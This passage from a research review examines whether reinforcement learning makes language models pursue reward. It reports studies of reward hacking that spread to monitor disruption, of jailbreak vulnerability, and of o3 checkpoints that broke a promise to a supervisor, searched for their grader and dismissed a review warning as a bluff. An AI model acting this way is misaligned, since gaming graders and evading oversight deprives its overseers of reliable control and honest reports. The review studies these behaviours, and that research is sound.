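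This is good evidence against premise 4 in its narrow sense, because similar rewarded behaviour led to different behaviour elsewhere. A defender can correctly reply that the prompt is part of the environment, so the two models never had the same training situation. That reply saves the strong version of the argument, which assumes the same environment as well as the same reward, but not the idea that the reward signal alone determines values. The same hack received the same reward under either prompt, yet a sentence that didn't affect the reward changed what the model learned from it.

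Later attempts to reproduce the wider misbehaviour had mixed results. In 2026, Sid Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute trained two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models on programming problems with three available hacks. The models consistently learned to hack but did not consistently become misaligned. In the best cases, the overall misalignment score was about 4 to 12 per cent, and it varied a lot between random seeds. Most of the misbehaviour consisted of disrupting a monitor or framing a colleague. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model made the models' written reasoning a less faithful guide to their behaviour, and may have reduced the misalignment.

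Yudelson and Ivanov found essentially no wider misalignment in the two models they trained to hack by reinforcement learning alone. Scores on MacDiarmid and colleagues' six tests stayed near zero, except that Kimi K2.5 sometimes disrupted a monitor, which it also did before training. They then tried the reverse of inoculation, with prompts that described hacking as evil or as a sign of a broken model. When they introduced such a prompt partway through training, reward and hacking fell briefly and then recovered. After about 50 more steps, the model hacked slightly more on one test but was no more misaligned. In the transcripts they read, the warning never came up in its reasoning.

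Both models did become broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them to copy insecure code, following an earlier experiment. The different results may be because documents about hacking teach a model to think of it as a single trait of a malicious character, while a model that discovers many separate tricks by trial and error may learn only a set of tricks. The reinforcement learning may also have been too short or not varied enough. The effect of an inoculation prompt therefore probably depends on what the model's earlier training taught it to associate with hacking. The failed reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model had learned to hack before it saw the warning.

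### Rewarding only honest answers

Training can also encourage hacking without rewarding a hack. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) describes an experiment with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on programming problems that each included one incorrect test. To pass every test, the model had to add a special case that gave the wrong answer. The researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if this required special cases, and it did so 28 per cent of the time. They sampled ten answers per problem and kept only honest ones, which left 146 examples, many of which they checked by hand. They then trained the model to reproduce these answers, including the reasoning before them.

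When the training prompts kept the instruction to pass the tests, the model hacked less afterwards. When the researchers removed that instruction from the prompts, the model hacked more on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. This is probably because training strengthened thoughts about passing the tests along with the honest programs, and without the instruction, nothing in the prompt explained those thoughts. Half of the honest answers mentioned the tests in their reasoning, 32 per cent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 per cent noticed that one was wrong. In some cases the model considered a workaround and then wrote the correct program.

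Alex Turner, who supervised the work, thinks the result supports his view that reward strengthens the computations that lead to it. If he is right, two models that give equally good answers can learn different things because they reached those answers in different ways. As a reader pointed out, the experiment shows that training on a line of reasoning makes that reasoning more common, but not that rewarding only the final answer strengthens whatever hidden computation produced it. The gradient favours the easiest change that makes the answer more likely, which could strengthen a different computation. Training on the programs without the reasoning would help to separate these possibilities.

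Training on the same 146 examples made GPT-4o hack more, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often to begin with, hacked less. Perhaps those two already thought about the tests so much that the honest programs influenced them more than the reasoning did. But in every model, removing the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it. Another reader expected that much longer training on the same honest answers would eventually reduce hacking below its original level, perhaps to zero. The same prediction follows from the convergence argument, but training on 146 examples is much too short to test it.

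## How earlier training persists through later training

Much longer training on the honest answers could remove the extra hacking only if later updates undo what earlier ones did. People who stress path dependence expect much of the earlier learning to survive, at least over any realistic length of training. Language models are a good place to look for this because developers train them in stages. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, fine-tuning teaches it to copy example answers, and later stages use preferences or rewards, so the model already has many habits before it receives its first reward.

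### Eight properties

In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger split path dependence into eight properties. The table shows what each property would look like in the office robots if path dependence were high. A circuit is a part of a network that performs one particular computation.

| Property | What it would mean for the robots |
|---|---|
| Variance between runs | Robots with different random seeds treat the open sack differently |
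| Sensitivity to the set-up | A small change in procedure changes what the robot does with the sack |
| Distinct clusters | Every robot either uses the sack or looks for the bin, with nothing in between |
| Stable clusters | A robot that joins one cluster early stays in it |
| Predictive power of the half-trained model | A test halfway through training shows what the finished robot will do |
| Sensitivity to early intervention | A few early lessons with sacks change the finished robot |
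| Survival of circuits | The finished robot still finds cans with the circuit it learned first |
| No simple formula for the inductive bias | To predict the final solution, you have to follow the order in which the robot learns things |

Hebbar and Hubinger suspect that these properties tend to occur together, but they have no proof, and exceptions are easy to imagine. If every robot first learns to find cans by their shine and never loses that circuit, a test halfway through training is informative, but the runs don't differ. If all the robots learn the same things until a chance event near the end of training, the finished robots differ, but an earlier test could not have shown how.

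Stable clusters also make interventions hard to judge. Ten lessons with sacks might wear off completely, while twenty might permanently move the robot into the other cluster. Developers who tried only ten would wrongly conclude that early lessons don't matter.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that models from the same pretraining run were vulnerable to much the same jailbreaks, even when their safety training was done separately. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it has learned to refuse. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, then made two versions of each model with the same safety training, for a total of 150 small models. They measured how often each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts worked on each model. Between two models from the same pretraining run, these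 rates had an average correlation of 0.984. For separate runs on the same data, the average was 0.811, hardly more than the 0.779 for runs on different data. Even repeating a run with the same seed gave only 0.844, because graphics processors don't reproduce a long calculation exactly.

The pretraining runs varied a lot, and each run's peculiarities survived safety training. But the dataset had a larger effect on the overall rate at which jailbreaks worked, accounting for 49 per cent of the variance, compared with 32 per cent for the pretraining run. The safety training in this experiment didn't include reinforcement learning.

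### How earlier learning affects later updates

In reinforcement learning, the policy produces its own training data, as with the corridor robot that kept going left. This is also true in GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method for training language models. GRPO samples several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so the update is zero if every answer earns the same reward.

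Suppose a model has to choose between two options and picks the first 99 per cent of the time. If it answers each prompt eight times, all eight answers will be the same for about 92 per cent of prompts. For a model that picks each option half the time, this happens for less than 1 per cent of prompts. The same reward and prompts therefore give the two models very different amounts of training.

Features learned early can also remove the gradient that would build competing features. The robot that predicted reward from the camera count alone had no error left to correct, so it never learned to use the litres of rubbish removed. Even when some error remains, the gradient can be much weaker. When a robot learns to classify outcomes with the standard logistic loss, the gradient on each weight is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the robot gives to the right answer. If a camera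 circuit raises p from 0.5 to 0.99, the gradient that would build a circuit to check the floor becomes 50 times weaker.

Hebbar and Hubinger expect this to matter most for circuits whose parts are useless until all of them are in place. They also describe an opposite possibility, in which a powerful general circuit develops late in training and wipes out many older ones because it handles more cases with fewer weights.

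Earlier training can also change a network's plasticity, which is how fast it learns from further training. If developers give two models the same hundred corrective updates, the less plastic one will keep more of its old behaviour.

### A penalty that matters even at convergence

Enough training might overcome all three of these obstacles, provided that the learner keeps exploring. A fourth mechanism remains even when training converges: the penalty that many recipes include for moving away from the starting model. With this penalty, training maximises

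E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, π_ref is the starting model, and β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the answers that the trained model gives. Moving a little probability from one answer to another changes the objective by the difference between their values of r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)). At the optimum no such move helps, so this quantity must be the same for every answer. It follows that

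π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Suppose there are two possible answers, with rewards of 1 and 0.8, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of the better answer by e², or about 7.4. If the starting model gives the better answer 1 per cent of the time, the optimal policy gives it 7 per cent of the time. If the starting model gives each answer half the time, the optimal policy gives the better one 88 per cent of the time. Further training changes neither figure. If the first model always gave the better answer, its reward would rise by about 0.2, but it would incur a penalty of 0.1 × ln 100 ≈ 0.46.

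A defender of the convergence argument can fairly say that the penalty is part of the reward, so the two models never had the same reward. The penalty even helps premise 3, because the penalised objective has only one best policy for each starting model. Without the penalty, several policies could tie for best, and the learning rule would determine which one training reached. But the best policy under the penalty depends on what pretraining left behind, so r alone doesn't determine where training ends.

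Some large runs drop the penalty, including those that follow the original DAPO recipe. Developers can also keep the penalty but periodically replace π_ref with the latest version of the model. Each completed round then multiplies the odds of the better answer by 7.4 again, so a model that starts out giving that answer 1 per cent of the time gives it 97 per cent of the time after four rounds.

### Six models that looked the same

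Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, tested whether a difference between models that ordinary evaluations miss can affect later training. They made six branches of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model that had been trained on about 49 billion tokens. Each branch was then trained on another 500 million tokens, about 1 per cent of the earlier amount, from a different source. The sources were general web pages, web pages selected with a different filter, mathematics, synthetic educational text, discussions of how AI systems should behave, and safety text. The safety text described harmful requests, unsafe draft replies and criticism of those drafts.

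All six branches then went through the same fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests. Afterwards they scored within about one point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability.

The next stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two given answers. The training pairs were meant to make the model more helpful, but the branches also became less likely to refuse harmful requests. Averaged over three tests, refusal fell by 32.2 points in the web branch and 24.0 in the safety branch. On the test with the largest gap, it fell by 51.9 points in the web branch and 35.7 in the safety branch. The educational text gave some protection, and the other sources little or none. The branch that read about how AI systems should behave had seen more explicit refusals than the safety branch, so memorised phrases probably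 don't explain the result.

Lu and colleagues also trained the web and safety branches with GRPO to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The branches reached similar accuracy, 59.4 and 58.7 per cent, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and only 6.1 points in the safety branch.

The reward in this experiment depended only on arithmetic. It neither encouraged nor discouraged refusing harmful requests, so the loss of refusal was a side effect. This is a clear case against premise 3 in its full sense, because models trained with the same reward behaved differently in situations it didn't cover. The experiment doesn't show that the difference would survive a reward that did cover refusals.

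To test the effect of order, Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on both the safety text and the filtered web text. When the safety text came last, the average loss of refusal was 20.9 points. When it came first, the loss was 35.9 points, so the protection had disappeared. The same data in a different order gave a different model, as path dependence predicts. But only the effect of the most recent training survived, and 500 million tokens of web text were enough to erase the effect of the safety text before it.

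The effect also shrank as the last 500 million tokens became a smaller share of the model's history. On the full set of test prompts, the protection was 9.1 points for the model that had read 49 billion tokens, 3.0 points after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. The 3.0-point figure is uncertain because the standard deviation between seeds was 4.5 points. One per cent of 4 trillion tokens is 40 billion, and these experiments don't show what a final window of that size would do.

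The evidence doesn't justify saying that the safety branch kept a value. The branch also refused harmless requests more often, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' answers were.

### Twins that receive the same rewards

Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, studied plasticity with a design from animal research, in which one animal controls what happens to it and a second receives the same treatment whatever it does. Two identical copies of a small Qwen model each played a game in which they answered A or B twice. One copy usually earned a reward if it answered B and then A, and rarely otherwise. The other copy received the same rewards in the same order, regardless of its answers.

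After 64 updates, Schulz kept only the weights and trained both copies on a new version of the game, with each of the four possible answer sequences as the target in turn. Over this training, the copies that had controlled their rewards improved by an average of 4.02 points more than their twins and did better in all eight pairs. On two of the targets, they started behind but were about 10 points ahead after four updates.

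Having control seems to have helped one copy more than lacking it hurt the other, because copies with no reward learning picked up the new game about as slowly as the twins without control. Much of the benefit came from practice. When Schulz trained other copies to imitate the answers of those with control, without the rewards, they gained 3.35 points over the copies with no reward learning, compared with 3.81 for the copies with control.

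A second experiment removed this difference in practice by training both copies on the same prewritten answers, with the same number of rewards. The copies differed only in which answers training strengthened. One was always rewarded for the same sequence of answers, and the other for answers chosen at random. The first copy then learned a new three-step task faster, by 8.67 points.

In the first experiment, however, both copies reached nearly the maximum score after 16 updates on the new game. Their earlier training had changed how fast they learned but not the score they reached, as the convergence argument predicts. Also, although the two copies received the same numbers as rewards, they were learning from different reward functions, because the second copy's answers could not change its reward.

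The result matters more if developers stop training early. Schulz built a simple linear model of each copy from its weights and used it to predict which copy would learn faster. The faster copy's advantage came from how each update changed its answers, and could not be seen in the answers it gave beforehand. A developer who compares two models only by their current answers could therefore underestimate how much correction one of them needs. The models in this experiment were tiny and played a button game, and nobody knows how large the effect would be in a commercial system.

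### The order of training stages

Two training updates usually don't commute, which means that their order affects the resulting weights. This is because the second update starts from the weights that the first one left. Suppose a weight starts at 0. Task A pulls it towards 1, task B pulls it towards 0, and each update covers a tenth of the distance. A followed by B takes the weight to 0.1 and then 0.09. B followed by A leaves it at 0 and then takes it to 0.1. The difference of 0.01 is proportional to the square of the step size. *Commutator Memory* (2026) reports that these effects of order are detectable in language models. After one update on each task, a simple statistic correctly matched two models trained in opposite orders to their orders in 66 of 72 cases.

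Such a trace may not last. If A and B keep alternating, the weight settles close to 0.5 whichever goes first. If each stage instead runs until the weight stops changing, the weight ends at the last stage's target, so the order matters a great deal but the first stage has no lasting effect.

Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, found something similar with whole stages of training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that started at 18.9 per cent accuracy on mathematics and science tests. The two stages were reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers and on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and a larger model scores each token.

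Reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 38.5 per cent, but distillation then lowered it to 28.4. With distillation first, the model finished at between 38.5 and 43.1 per cent, depending on when it switched to reinforcement learning. The comparison isn't exact, because the two orders used different problems at each stage. Distillation alone gave 29.2 per cent, about the same as reinforcement learning followed by distillation. Distillation seems to have overwritten much of what the model had learned from reinforcement learning.

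Acikgoz and colleagues also ran a better test of persistence, in which every model went through the same last stage of reinforcement learning. Before that stage, they trained some models by distillation and others by fine-tuning on the larger model's correct answers. The two groups started reinforcement learning with similar accuracy, but after 260 steps the distilled models had reached 38.5 to 43.1 per cent and the fine-tuned models 33.4 to 36.8 per cent. The fine-tuned models had stopped improving by step 100, though this plateau, like fitted reward ceilings, may not be permanent.

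The most direct evidence about values comes from opinion surveys. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used questions that most American Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. They fine-tuned eleven copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different mixtures of the two parties' answers, then tried to restore an even balance with further training.

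A second round of fine-tuning could bring every copy back to an even balance, as long as 40 to 60 per cent of the new answers came from each party. DPO on an evenly mixed set left the copies close to their original preferences. DPO needed a clear majority of answers from the other party to bring a strongly partisan copy back to an even balance. When the further training included GRPO, some copies could not reach that balance with any mixture.

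The penalty formula helps explain the DPO result, because DPO's optimal policy has the same form. If each party's answer is preferred half the time, neither has a higher implied reward, so the optimal policy keeps the starting model's odds between the two answers. For GRPO, Liu and colleagues point out that the training signal weakens when most of a model's sampled answers agree. For example, a copy that always gives the Republican answer never produces a Democratic one to reward.

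Reversing a preference didn't always remove it. When Liu and colleagues scaled down the weight changes from the last stage in models with two stages of training, roughly half of the answers switched back if that stage had reversed the original preference, but at most 1 per cent switched if it had kept it. This is partly expected, since the scaling weakened the stage that caused the reversal. But models with a clear preference after the first stage also tended to be more resistant to instructions to change their answers than models that started out neutral, even when their final preferences were similar.

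### Random rewards and the limits of the starting model

In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues found that training with random rewards can greatly improve some models, which should not happen if the reward signal determines everything a model learns. According to a review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a well-known mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. When rewards are random, every policy has the same expected reward, so every policy is optimal. Any consistent improvement must therefore come from the model, its prompts and the update rule.

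Shao and colleagues attributed the gains to clipping, a limit on updates that DAPO also uses. They thought it favoured habits the model already had, such as reasoning in computer code. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues instead that Qwen had already seen the test. Given the first 60 per cent of each problem, Qwen could complete 54.6 per cent of the problems, while a Llama model could complete 3.8 per cent. On newly created arithmetic problems, only correct rewards led to steady improvement.

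*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also found signs of memorised answers in Qwen models. On a different test, where gains were small, the model improved on the same questions under correct, incorrect and random rewards, perhaps because it had only learned to format its answers better. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) questions both the clipping and contamination explanations. It proposes that stronger models benefit from random rewards because they write fewer wrong answers for those rewards to reinforce.

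These explanations differ on what the model brought from pretraining, but all give the starting model a large role. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated that role from the effect of the model's own answers. They took two versions of one OLMo model, one from the end of pretraining and one trained on a further 5 billion tokens of more carefully selected data. Each version wrote a set of answers to arithmetic problems. The researchers attached random rewards to both sets, then trained both versions on each set.

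When both versions trained on the later version's answers, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. When both trained on the earlier version's answers, the later version gained 4.5 points and the earlier one gained 0.6. Both versions received the same answers and rewards in each comparison, so the difference can't come from one of them producing better training data. The same training must have had different effects because the versions had different weights.

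Individual runs varied widely. Across twelve versions from the later stage of training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. The starting model also mattered when rewards were correct. Two versions that both began at 3.5 per cent accuracy reached 8.5 and 55 per cent in their best runs after 500 steps of reinforcement learning.

Researchers also debate whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its pretraining made possible. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving them many attempts at each problem. With few attempts, the models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems, but with enough attempts the original models caught up or overtook them. A model that solves a problem on average once in 200 attempts has a 72 per cent chance of solving it at least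 once in 256. Reinforcement learning can make such a model solve the problem reliably without giving it a new ability.

Researchers at Nvidia later challenged this conclusion. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps, periodically replacing the reference model in the penalty. They reported that the trained model solved some problems that the original model failed on every attempt. The limits Yue and colleagues found may therefore apply to short or heavily penalised training rather than to reinforcement learning in general.

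### Evidence that differences fade

Language models tend to learn simple tasks in a similar order during pretraining. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracked 91 such tasks in models from four families, with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. They recorded when each model first reached a fixed accuracy on each task. Across 45 pairs of models, the order in which the models reached that accuracy had an average correlation of 0.81. The models learned copying first and multi-step arithmetic late.

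This is good evidence that abilities don't depend much on the details of a run. It is weaker evidence about values, because training strongly favored learning to copy text and add numbers in all these models, whereas a reward may not determine which of two motivations a model learns. The order was also consistent only when every task had the same threshold, and not when the threshold was a fraction of each model's best score on the task.

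The order of the training data may also matter less than expected. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained models on the same text in random order and in several orders based on vocabulary. In a statistical analysis of the weights, they found that training went through the same sequence of phases whatever the order, but the time spent in each phase varied. Random order made training less stable in the smallest models, but the difference was smaller at 410 million parameters.

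Most of the experiments that support path dependence are too short to show what happens in the limit. If the difference between two models halves every 1,000 updates, 87 per cent of it remains after 200 updates, and few experiments could distinguish this from a permanent difference. In Lu and colleagues' arithmetic task, both branches still got about 40 per cent of answers wrong when training ended.

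Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, tried to measure the permanent part. They defined it as

Δ = lim (t → ∞) [loss after other data first − loss after target data first]

To approximate the limit of training, one study trained image classifiers until performance on the target task stopped changing. Some networks first learned random labels for images, while others started on the real task. Small networks that began with random labels remained less accurate on the real task than those that started on it. In networks with far more weights than the task needed, the difference almost disappeared. Small networks reused more of the units that had been active on the random labels, which suggests large ones had spare capacity for the new task. However, a quarter of the later updates still used random labels, so the earlier training never completely stopped.

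Harwani and Zheng also trained language models with up to 1 billion parameters. Models trained on code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half of training ended up worse at predicting English than models trained on English throughout. In this case, larger size didn't remove the difference, but the researchers had increased the amount of data along with the size, so the larger models had little spare capacity. Some of the gap may simply reflect that the English-only models trained on far more English, although Harwani and Zheng consider each half long enough for performance to have largely converged.

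## Whether more training makes models pursue reward itself

Even if the differences between training runs never fade completely, training could still push every model towards pursuing reward. For a network that learns by policy gradient, this weaker claim needs evidence that updates make the network pursue reward, not just get better at the tasks that earn it.

### Turner's argument from credit assignment

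In 2022, Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning will not generally produce agents whose main aim is reward. Credit assignment strengthens the computations that led to a rewarded action. When the office robot first drops a can into the bin, those computations concern cans, bins and its own gripper. The robot does not yet have any computations about the number the camera sends, so the update cannot strengthen them. Turner saw no more reason to expect the robot to develop an early aim of getting reward than an aim of keeping the office's blue walls blue.

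The robot may later learn how its training works, but Turner argues that by then it already wants to clear up rubbish. It can foresee that seizing the camera would reinforce that behaviour and leave the floor dirty, so it leaves the camera alone. Turner still expected capable agents to acquire some weaker values about reward. He later limited the argument to model-free policy gradient methods, in which the learning algorithm does not plan with a model of the environment.

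Language models are different because, as Turner conceded in 2025, pretraining can give them thoughts about reward from the start. He added that training on human feedback might well reinforce these thoughts, and that this is an empirical question. His account of credit assignment can then support the opposite conclusion. If a model sometimes thinks about what the hidden tests probably check, and such thoughts tend to precede high reward, training will make them more common.

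### Measuring the grader gap

A model that pursues the grader's approval is hard to tell apart from one that does what its developers intend, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues told the two apart by changing what models believed about the grader.

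The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. For one copy, the documents described an OpenAI code grader that gives higher scores to list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in Python) and users who prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way round. Both copies then wrote code in response to prompts that mentioned neither preference. If R is the share of answers that use feature f, G is the grader and D is the opposing authority, then

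grader gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

A positive gap means that the model tends to follow the grader. A gap of 100 points would mean that it always does.

The setup includes an opposing authority because models draw conclusions about one party from what they learn about another. In early experiments with a single authority, a model that aimed to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required list comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must support EU law, so it wrote list comprehensions. Similarly, a model that only aims to help users might assume that users like whatever the grader likes. Putting the preferences in the prompt doesn't work well either, since capable models often recognise this as a test and choose the answer they think the testers want.

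For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues converted each rate to log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)), before subtracting. On this scale, a rise from 50 to 60 per cent counts about the same as a rise from 90 to 93 per cent. The conversion matters when a model already uses a feature nearly all the time, so its rate has little room to rise.

To check the measure on models with known aims, they trained three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly identified the favoured authority for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did so and the training had not fully overcome it.

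A further test used two models from Redwood Research that had learned through reinforcement learning to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. For list comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5 it rose from 2 to 15 points, which fits Redwood Research's impression that the training had affected Kimi less strongly. The synthetic documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, so a narrow habit of editing test files can't easily explain why the gap widened.

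### The trend during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved copies) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The comparison covered three features of coding style and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. They fine-tuned 36 models for each checkpoint.

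Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap between the grader and each of the other three authorities (users, the leadership and EU law) trended upwards. The estimated probability that the gap was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first was 1.000 for all three. The gaps among those three authorities stayed flat or changed much less. The corresponding probabilities were 0.623 for users and the leadership, 0.835 for the leadership and EU law, and 0.980 for users and EU law, so the last of these gaps probably grew too, but only a little.

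The trend was clear on short Python problems, but on coding tasks that involved an ethical dilemma, the gap between grader and users probably shrank. The probabilities account for the limited number of answers but not for chance differences between fine-tuning runs, because each setting had only one run. When the researchers repeated one setting five times, with a smaller model and an earlier recipe, the final rates differed by at most about 4 points.

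A more serious worry is that later checkpoints may make more use of what they read. All four checkpoints could answer direct questions about the grader's preferences, but the later ones mentioned the documents more often while they worked. On ten of the task sets, among the fifth of answers with the longest reasoning, the share that mentioned them rose from roughly 1 per cent to 11 per cent. The grader gap still increased when the researchers kept only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, but this check is weak because it left at most 1.1 per cent of the earliest checkpoint's answers on each of those ten task sets. The controls are more persuasive, because a general improvement in using the documents should also have widened at least some of the gaps between other authorities, and those gaps stayed flat.

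Preferences about loops and quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with preferences about honesty. In one task, the model needs a file-editing tool but can get access to it only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and a leadership that demands honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

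| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint had broken the promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it read any of the documents. Learning that the grader wanted honesty therefore changed its behaviour, even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished. In one example of its reasoning, the late model recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, worked out that the grader only runs unit tests, and broke the promise. A second task, which pressures the model to falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar result, with a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late.

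These results supply much of the support that the weaker claim lacked for networks that learn by policy gradient. More training made the model more likely to do what the grader rewarded when its developers wanted something else. But the results don't show that the model values reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues count models that try to satisfy the grader as a means to something else as reward-seeking, and earlier sections described several motives that would produce the same behaviour here.

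### What the model wrote about its grader

The model's written reasoning shows the same trend. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. For example, a model playing an employee who has to file a report might guess which keywords the scoring program checks for. Such reasoning became more common over o3's training, in tests of both ability and alignment. The share of answers in alignment tests that identified the situation as an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although the training had included no alignment tasks.

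Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. In the task about falsifying reports, the reasoning stayed about the same length while the share that discussed oversight rose steadily. The model also searched more often for the program that would grade it. It rarely succeeded in cheating during this part of training, so frequent rewards for cheating can't explain the increase either. Thinking about the grader was apparently useful for ordinary tasks as well.

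A model can work out what a grader will reward and then do something else. In a task where the model had to report its own answers to a survey on power-seeking, its reasoning about oversight increased, but its rate of misaligned actions ended up about where it started.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a more direct test. The user asks for an odd or an even number, and a stray piece of grading data in the prompt indicates that the opposite kind earns the reward. The late o3 checkpoint followed the grading data more often than the early one did. This increase appeared when the label was "score" or "grade", but not when it was "cost" or "loss", so the model wasn't just following any number that stood out. It also decoded a hint written in Brainfuck, a nearly unreadable programming language.

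The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt explained that doing so would be misaligned and unwanted. Warning the model that a person would review its reasoning didn't always stop it either, and it sometimes decided the warning was a bluff. One commenter argued that a model with a long-term plan would be unlikely to give itself away over something so trivial, which suggested to them that this one simply wanted the reward. Another replied that the model might correctly expect no serious retraining if developers caught it, and that its reasoning was too convoluted to show which explanation was right.

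### After safety training

OpenAI gave o3 further training before release, including safety training, and the released model followed the hints in the number task less often than the late checkpoint. The effect on its reasoning varied a great deal between tasks, as Schoen and Nitishinskaya's figures show:

| Task | Reasoning about oversight, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task that is impossible to complete | 62.1% | 58.3% |
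| Pressure to falsify a report | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Quiz where a high score blocks the model's release | 23.5% | 54.5% |

In the report task, misaligned actions also fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had come to care about honest reports, had learned that graders reward them, or had learned to think about graders without writing it down. In the quiz, misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent.

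A defender of the convergence argument would see safety training as a change of reward, and so would expect it to change behaviour. But a model that seeks reward will behave well under a good reward without changing its aim. Developers can't rule this out by checking that misbehaviour has stopped. They would have to test the finished model with an experiment like the one with the promise.

### Why broad training might favour reward-seeking

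Mallen and Shlegeris expect varied training to favour general motives such as reward-seeking, which are useful in every task. A toy model from 2026 puts this idea into mathematical form. Suppose that on a given task a model thinks about reward with probability p. When it does, it succeeds with probability s, and when it relies on habits specific to the task, it succeeds with probability h. Then

expected reward = p·s + (1 − p)·h

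Raising p helps only while s is greater than h. Suppose s stays at 0.8, h starts at 0.5 and p starts at 1 in 1,000. Policy gradient changes the log-odds of p in proportion to p(1 − p)(s − h), and the log-odds of h in proportion to (1 − p)h(1 − h). At the start, the log-odds of h therefore change about 800 times faster than those of p. On a single task, the local habits catch up before p has risen much, and thinking about reward loses its advantage.

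Suppose the model trains on many tasks that each need their own habits but share the same p. Each task improves its own h, and all of them raise p. With these numbers, thinking about reward becomes the usual approach once there are roughly 1,200 tasks. If p starts at 1 in 100, about a tenth as many tasks are enough. The full version of the toy model also lets s improve with practice and lets skills carry over partly from one task to another. In its simulations too, the rarer thoughts about reward are at the start, the more varied the training has to be before they become usual.

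The result depends on the assumptions that thinking about reward helps on average and that it carries over to new tasks at least as well as other skills do. There is some evidence for the first. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that interfering with Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader lowered the model's training reward. The second is less certain. Arithmetic and careful planning also carry over between tasks, and a model that gets better at them may have less to gain from guessing what the grader checks. Thinking about the grader may also be useless without skill at the task itself, since knowing that a function's tests cover negative numbers doesn't help a model that can't write the function.

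Nobody has checked the toy model against a real training run in detail, and researchers have only recently begun measuring the quantities involved. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for calculating which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several models and training pipelines.

The toy model supports the weaker claim but undermines the strong one. Once h has caught up with s, every value of p earns the same reward, so training no longer favours any particular value. Where p ends up depends on its starting value, which comes from pretraining, and on how fast each habit is learned. A learning rule that gave more credit to general reasoning than to local habits could leave a model seeking reward where another rule would not. In the extreme case, a model could earn full reward on a finite set of tasks by memorising a good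 response to each, and endless training on those tasks would never require it to think about reward.

### Reward optimisers inside simple learners

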